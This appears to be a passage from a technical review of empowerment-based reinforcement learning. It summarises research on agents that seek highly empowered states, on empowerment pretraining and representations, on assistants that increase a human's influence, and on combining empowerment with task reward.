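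Salge and colleagues claimed that empowerment is a proxy for fitness in animals. Food, water, shelter and mates matter far more to an animal than the exact position of a pebble. The claim can still hold if evolution has given animals senses that mostly register differences that matter to them, because empowerment counts only what the agent can sense. One could test this by measuring how much of what an animal can both sense and influence affects its survival.

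## Agents trained to be ready

To seek out well-placed states, an agent must first recognise them, which outside small grids means estimating their empowerment from experience. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* explains why this takes so many trials. To judge one set of skills in one state, the agent has to run many of those skills from there, and it may have to judge thousands of slightly different sets to find the best one. It has to do this for every state it might visit.

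### One policy to get ready, others to act

Ji and colleagues reduce this burden by training two policies side by side. In each episode, the first policy runs for 100 steps with the goal of reaching a state of high potential empowerment. A skill policy then takes over, receives a random label and acts for several hundred steps. It trains by mutual information skill learning, with a classifier that takes the state at the handover and a later state as inputs.

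To reward the first policy in each state, the program predicts how much eight randomly drawn skills would earn from there and averages the predictions. If the predictions are accurate, this average estimates a lower bound on the state's potential empowerment. For the first 30% of training, the skills' reward leaves out the same term that Zheng and colleagues dropped, because omitting it encourages the skills to travel. The program then phases the term back in, because without it the average doesn't estimate empowerment.

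In one test, a four-legged robot moved around a closed arena with a ball in it. When empowerment covered the robot's whole state, the robot learned a first policy of walking to the middle and staying there, and skills that took it from there in different directions. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the robot learned to go to the ball first and then kick it in different directions. In another test, a robot gripper learned to wait beside three cubes and then use its skills to knock them around.

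Two earlier methods that estimate empowerment from fixed action sequences did worse. Their robots barely moved when they had the whole state to control. One method's robot sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where it could do less with it. The ball test isn't very demanding, since the robot starts close to the ball. The gripper starts far from the cubes, so its success is better evidence.

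The largest test was a version of Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. After a billion steps, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier method without rewards unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent collected wood, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training, it also built a shelter out of plants and tables when enemies appeared.

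Ji and colleagues had to choose what the agent should control. In Crafter they counted only changes to its inventory, because otherwise a skill could score by lowering the agent's health. Several of the achievements involve collecting or making things, so this choice already steers the agent towards them. The highest achievement count, more than nine, came from a version that never restored the missing term and so wasn't maximising an estimate of empowerment. The tests show that the agent can find places where it has many skills, but none gave it a new task at the handover, so they don't show that it would do better there on a task announced later.

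### Practice before the task arrives

In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) first trained agents in a grid where empowerment can be computed exactly, using the empowerment of each cell as the reward. They then replaced this reward with one for reaching a goal, and the agents continued learning from the policy they already had.

As in the maze of Klyubin and colleagues, a long horizon makes empowerment nearly the same everywhere, in this grid at 32 steps. Schneider and colleagues therefore add up the empowerment for all horizons, giving longer ones less weight:

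$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{K=1}^{H} \lambda^{K-1}\,\mathcal{E}_K(s)$$

They call this discounted empowerment and set $\lambda$ to 0.95. Suppose an agent in a corridor of five cells can step left, step right or stay. The table gives its empowerment in bits, with the sum taken over horizons of one to four steps.

| Position | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
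| End of the corridor | 1 | 1.58 | 2.32 | 6.30 |
| Next to the end | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 | 7.57 |
| Middle | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 7.88 |

The sum ranks all three positions, whereas one step is too few to distinguish the middle cell from its neighbours, and four steps are too many to distinguish any of the cells.

Schneider and colleagues tested the simpler learning methods on every possible goal, with 835 runs for each method. With REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it collects, pretrained agents needed clearly less experience than agents that started from scratch. Pretraining helped less with a method that also learns the values of states, and it had no clear advantage with PPO, a widely used refinement. DQN, which learns the value of each action, improved faster after pretraining and performed better in the end. Schneider and colleagues suspect that pretraining mainly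 makes learning less erratic, which PPO already does by other means.

They also compared two ways of preparing. One policy chose its actions to send as much information as possible from its current position, which matches the best starting point in Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine's theorem. The other went to highly empowered cells. Both helped, but the second needed less experience to learn a goal. This result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that an agent can change its behaviour without searching for the change.

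The agents in these comparisons were either pretrained with empowerment as the reward or not pretrained. An agent pretrained with a reward for walking to the middle of the grid might have gained as much, so the results support pretraining more strongly than the choice of empowerment as the reward.

### What an agent learns to notice

A classifier can identify a skill only if it picks out the parts of an observation that the skill affects. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) study what such a classifier learns about the world in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*. Their classifier takes a starting state and a later state as input, and can encode the two differently.

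The forward representation, which encodes the starting state, groups states that offer the same possible futures. If two spots in a maze differ only in the colour of the walls, they get the same code. So do two versions of a game in which the buttons for jumping and crouching are swapped. The backward representation, which encodes the later state, groups states that the agent reaches in the same ways. Suppose an agent walks up to a door that is locked half the time. It reaches the locked door and the unlocked door by the same actions, so they share a backward code. Their forward codes differ because the agent can go through only the unlocked door.

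Many earlier methods used one encoding for both purposes. In a small example, Bastankhah and colleagues gave two later states the same code because the same futures could follow from both. The classifier could no longer identify which skill had led to which state, and the measurable empowerment fell from 0.69 to 0.

They also prove that an agent can maximise empowerment while ignoring any feature that its actions don't affect and that doesn't affect what its actions do. The encodings then leave out this feature too, provided that the policy and the classifier use only the information they need. To test this, they added random numbers to the observations of a robot in a maze and of the four-legged robot, and random pixels to images of a simulated kitchen. Changing the real features altered the encoding at least about 1,000 times as much as changing the noise did. In the maze, this held even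 for much larger networks, which had plenty of room to store the noise.

The researchers then froze the encoding and trained a new agent on top of it to earn a reward. In all three settings, this agent did much better than one that learned directly from the noisy observations. Any method that removes noise should do better than that second agent. But Bastankhah and colleagues also tested bisimulation, which groups states that have similar rewards and lead to similar states, and found that it remained sensitive to noise correlated over time.

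Leaving features out can be a problem for an agent waiting for a task. In the warehouse, the agent can't influence where the parcel turns up, and the parcel's location doesn't change where the lifts go, so this encoding discards that location. The agent would be ready to go to any store but wouldn't notice which one it was needed in. It would have to receive the announcement separately, as a goal-conditioned policy does.

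### Control over one's own knowledge

An agent may face its next task in a different world, where the places it has learned to reach no longer exist. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies empowerment to what the agent knows. In its Minecraft example, one agent devotes all its effort to a wooden fortress suited to its forest, while another learns building techniques and the properties of materials. If both move to a desert, only the second agent has anything it can use there.

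Zhou and colleagues call their measure representational empowerment. It has the same form as the original, but edits to the agent's knowledge take the place of actions, and the resulting knowledge takes the place of the future state:

$$\mathcal{R}_T(z) = \max_{p(u)} I(U;\, Z_T \mid Z_0 = z)$$

Here $z$ is the agent's current knowledge, $U$ is a series of $T$ edits to it, such as adding, removing or refining a rule, and $Z_T$ is the resulting knowledge. An agent that composes melodies scores well if it can combine a rule for repeating notes with a rule for broken chords, whereas a single program that could produce any melody would score badly if every adjustment changed it unpredictably.

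Taken literally, the measure treats a reworded rule as a new version of the agent's knowledge, even though the rewording doesn't enable the agent to do anything new. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) deals with this familiar problem by treating two versions as the same if they let the agent achieve the same goals.

An experiment tested whether people choose what to represent in this way. In a game about alchemy, 70 people changed the temperature, colour or weight of flasks to learn how the flasks affected each other. Before each change, they chose whether to see the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer results distinguished more values but were noisier. Representational empowerment favoured medium detail, and people chose it 43% of the time, compared with 38% for fine and 19% for coarse. The share of medium choices rose from 35% to 46% over four tasks,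 and people who chose medium detail more often achieved slightly more goals (a correlation of 0.24).

This may partly reflect a preference for the middle of three options, since medium was the recommended level throughout. However, Dai and colleagues accounted for people's individual preferences when they compared models, and representational empowerment still best predicted the level of detail people chose. Ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask and property they changed.

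In simulations, the researchers varied how an agent chose its level of detail and its experiments. They scored its final map of causes from 0 to 1, based on how many of its links were correct and how many of the true links it had found. On new tasks, an agent that used representational empowerment for the level of detail and ordinary empowerment for the experiments scored 0.70. Choosing the experiments at random lowered the score to 0.51, and choosing the level of detail at random lowered it to 0.38. An agent that used ordinary empowerment for both choices scored only 0.12, because it always favoured fine detail, which offers more distinguishable states, however noisy they are.

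The last experiment removed the fixed menu. A large language model proposed rules for two kinds of grid game, one about fetching objects and unlocking doors and one with monsters. The program scored each proposed rule $\sigma$ by

$$\hat V(\sigma) = q(\sigma) \sum_g \big[\,\hat p(g \mid M + \sigma) - \hat p(g \mid M)\,\big] - \lambda c_\sigma$$

where $M$ is the agent's current model, $\hat p$ is its success rate at a practice goal $g$, $q$ is the estimated chance that the rule is valid, and $c_\sigma$ is the cost of keeping it. The program kept a general rule for fetching a key before moving on, but dropped a rule for picking up an object at one particular position. On new levels, the agent succeeded 47% of the time in the first game and 48% in the second. An agent that kept every reliable rule managed 3% and 6%. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

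This score adds up gains in success over a sample of goals, so it is closer to readiness than to channel capacity, and it depends on which goals are sampled. On one new level, the agent had to put two pairs of objects next to each other, and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. The language model had never generated a practice goal that involved a relation between two objects, so no rule about such relations could score well enough to be kept.

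### Making someone else ready

An agent can also be trained to increase a person's readiness. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains an assistant to increase the person's effective empowerment, measured as the mutual information between the person's current action and later states. The more usual approach is to infer what the person wants and help with that, which can go badly if the inference is wrong.

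The assistant estimates the person's influence by learning two predictions of the future, one that uses the person's action and one that doesn't. If knowing the action improves the prediction a lot, the person has a lot of influence. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two predictions, and it aims to keep this reward high over time.

The main test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players stood in for the person. The table gives average scores in three kitchens, with three other assistants for comparison. One inferred the person's reward, one used an earlier measure of empowerment based on how widely random behaviour spreads, and one acted at random.

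| Kitchen | Raises influence | Infers reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, beating the random assistant by 21% to 40%. The other two trained assistants were weak baselines, since neither clearly beat the random assistant in any kitchen.

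With effective empowerment, the assistant responds to what the person actually does, which keeps it from creating options that nobody uses. But if someone in Room 1 of the warehouse always takes the left lift, their choice there carries no information whether or not the lift works, so the assistant would have no reason to repair it for their sake. The paper itself warns that increasing empowerment can conflict with people's goals. Having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage anyone from having one.

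*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants, which often suggest a long block of code that goes wrong partway through. The assistant in the paper learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. Each training example starts at a random point in a program written by a person. A language model estimates the probability of each next word, and the example ends before the words' combined probability falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the assistant learns to suggest the first three, which have a combined probability of about 0.65.

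In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted them 31% more often. When a language model simulated the programmer, the success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher than with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation. These results suggest that stopping early is useful, but the link to empowerment is loose because predictability gives only an approximate upper limit on how much a choice matters. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict without affecting what the program does.

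Others have used effective empowerment to evaluate agents. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) calculates it from text records of what an agent did. According to Ellis and colleagues, this measure correlates strongly with success at web tasks.

When more than one person is present, someone has to decide whose readiness counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an assistant that serves one simulated user while a simulated bystander acts in the same space. The assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves them with less effective empowerment than a reference assistant would. The paper shows that this can happen even in very simple settings. For example, an assistant would disempower a bystander by holding the warehouse's only working lift for its user.

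### When the reward is already known

If an agent already has a task, time spent keeping other options open may be wasted. Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, put both aims into one objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\alpha\, r_t + \beta \ln \frac{p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)\right]$$

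The second term compares the action's probability given its result with its probability beforehand. On average, it equals the information that the agent's actions give about the next state. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much reward and information count, respectively. Leibfried and colleagues prove that the optimal state values are unique and that a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds them.

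Suppose that for a single ride from Room 1, the reward is 1 at A and 0 at B, and $\alpha$ is 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the best policy gives up some reward by going to B 12% of the time, because always going to A would carry no information. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it almost always goes to A.

In a second version, the agent first learns the empowerment of each state and then receives it as a bonus added to the reward. The conflict can be more serious here. Suppose an agent waits at a crossing with 2 bits of empowerment, and one road leads to a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. With a discount of 0.9 and a bonus of $\beta$ per bit at every step, waiting forever is worth $20\beta$ and going to the goal is worth $1 + 2\beta$. If $\beta$ is above about 0.056, the agent never finishes its task. Leibfried and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid. When empowerment was the only aim,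 the doorway and the middles of the rooms had high values, but the goal had a low value because reaching it ended the episode.

They tested both versions on simulated robots, with ten runs per method. Both learned faster at first on three pendulum tasks. The combined objective also sped up early learning for a four-legged robot, and the bonus helped a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. But neither version was consistently better than soft actor-critic, a strong standard method that rewards varied actions whether or not they affect anything. Leibfried and colleagues attributed this to tasks in which the reward lies in states with little empowerment. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) combined the two aims for agents that learn from images with distracting backgrounds. It reports that these agents needed less experience than agents trained on reward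 alone.

Empowerment seems to help most at the beginning of training, when the agent doesn't yet know how to earn its reward. Leibfried and colleagues suggest changing the balance between empowerment and reward during training, but they leave open how.

Once an agent is competent, the right weight on readiness depends on how likely another task is to follow. Suppose one way of finishing a task gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent able to do a quarter of the possible next tasks. Another way gives 0.9 and leaves it able to do three quarters of them. If completing a next task also gives a reward of 1, the second way is better only if the chance of getting one is above 20%.
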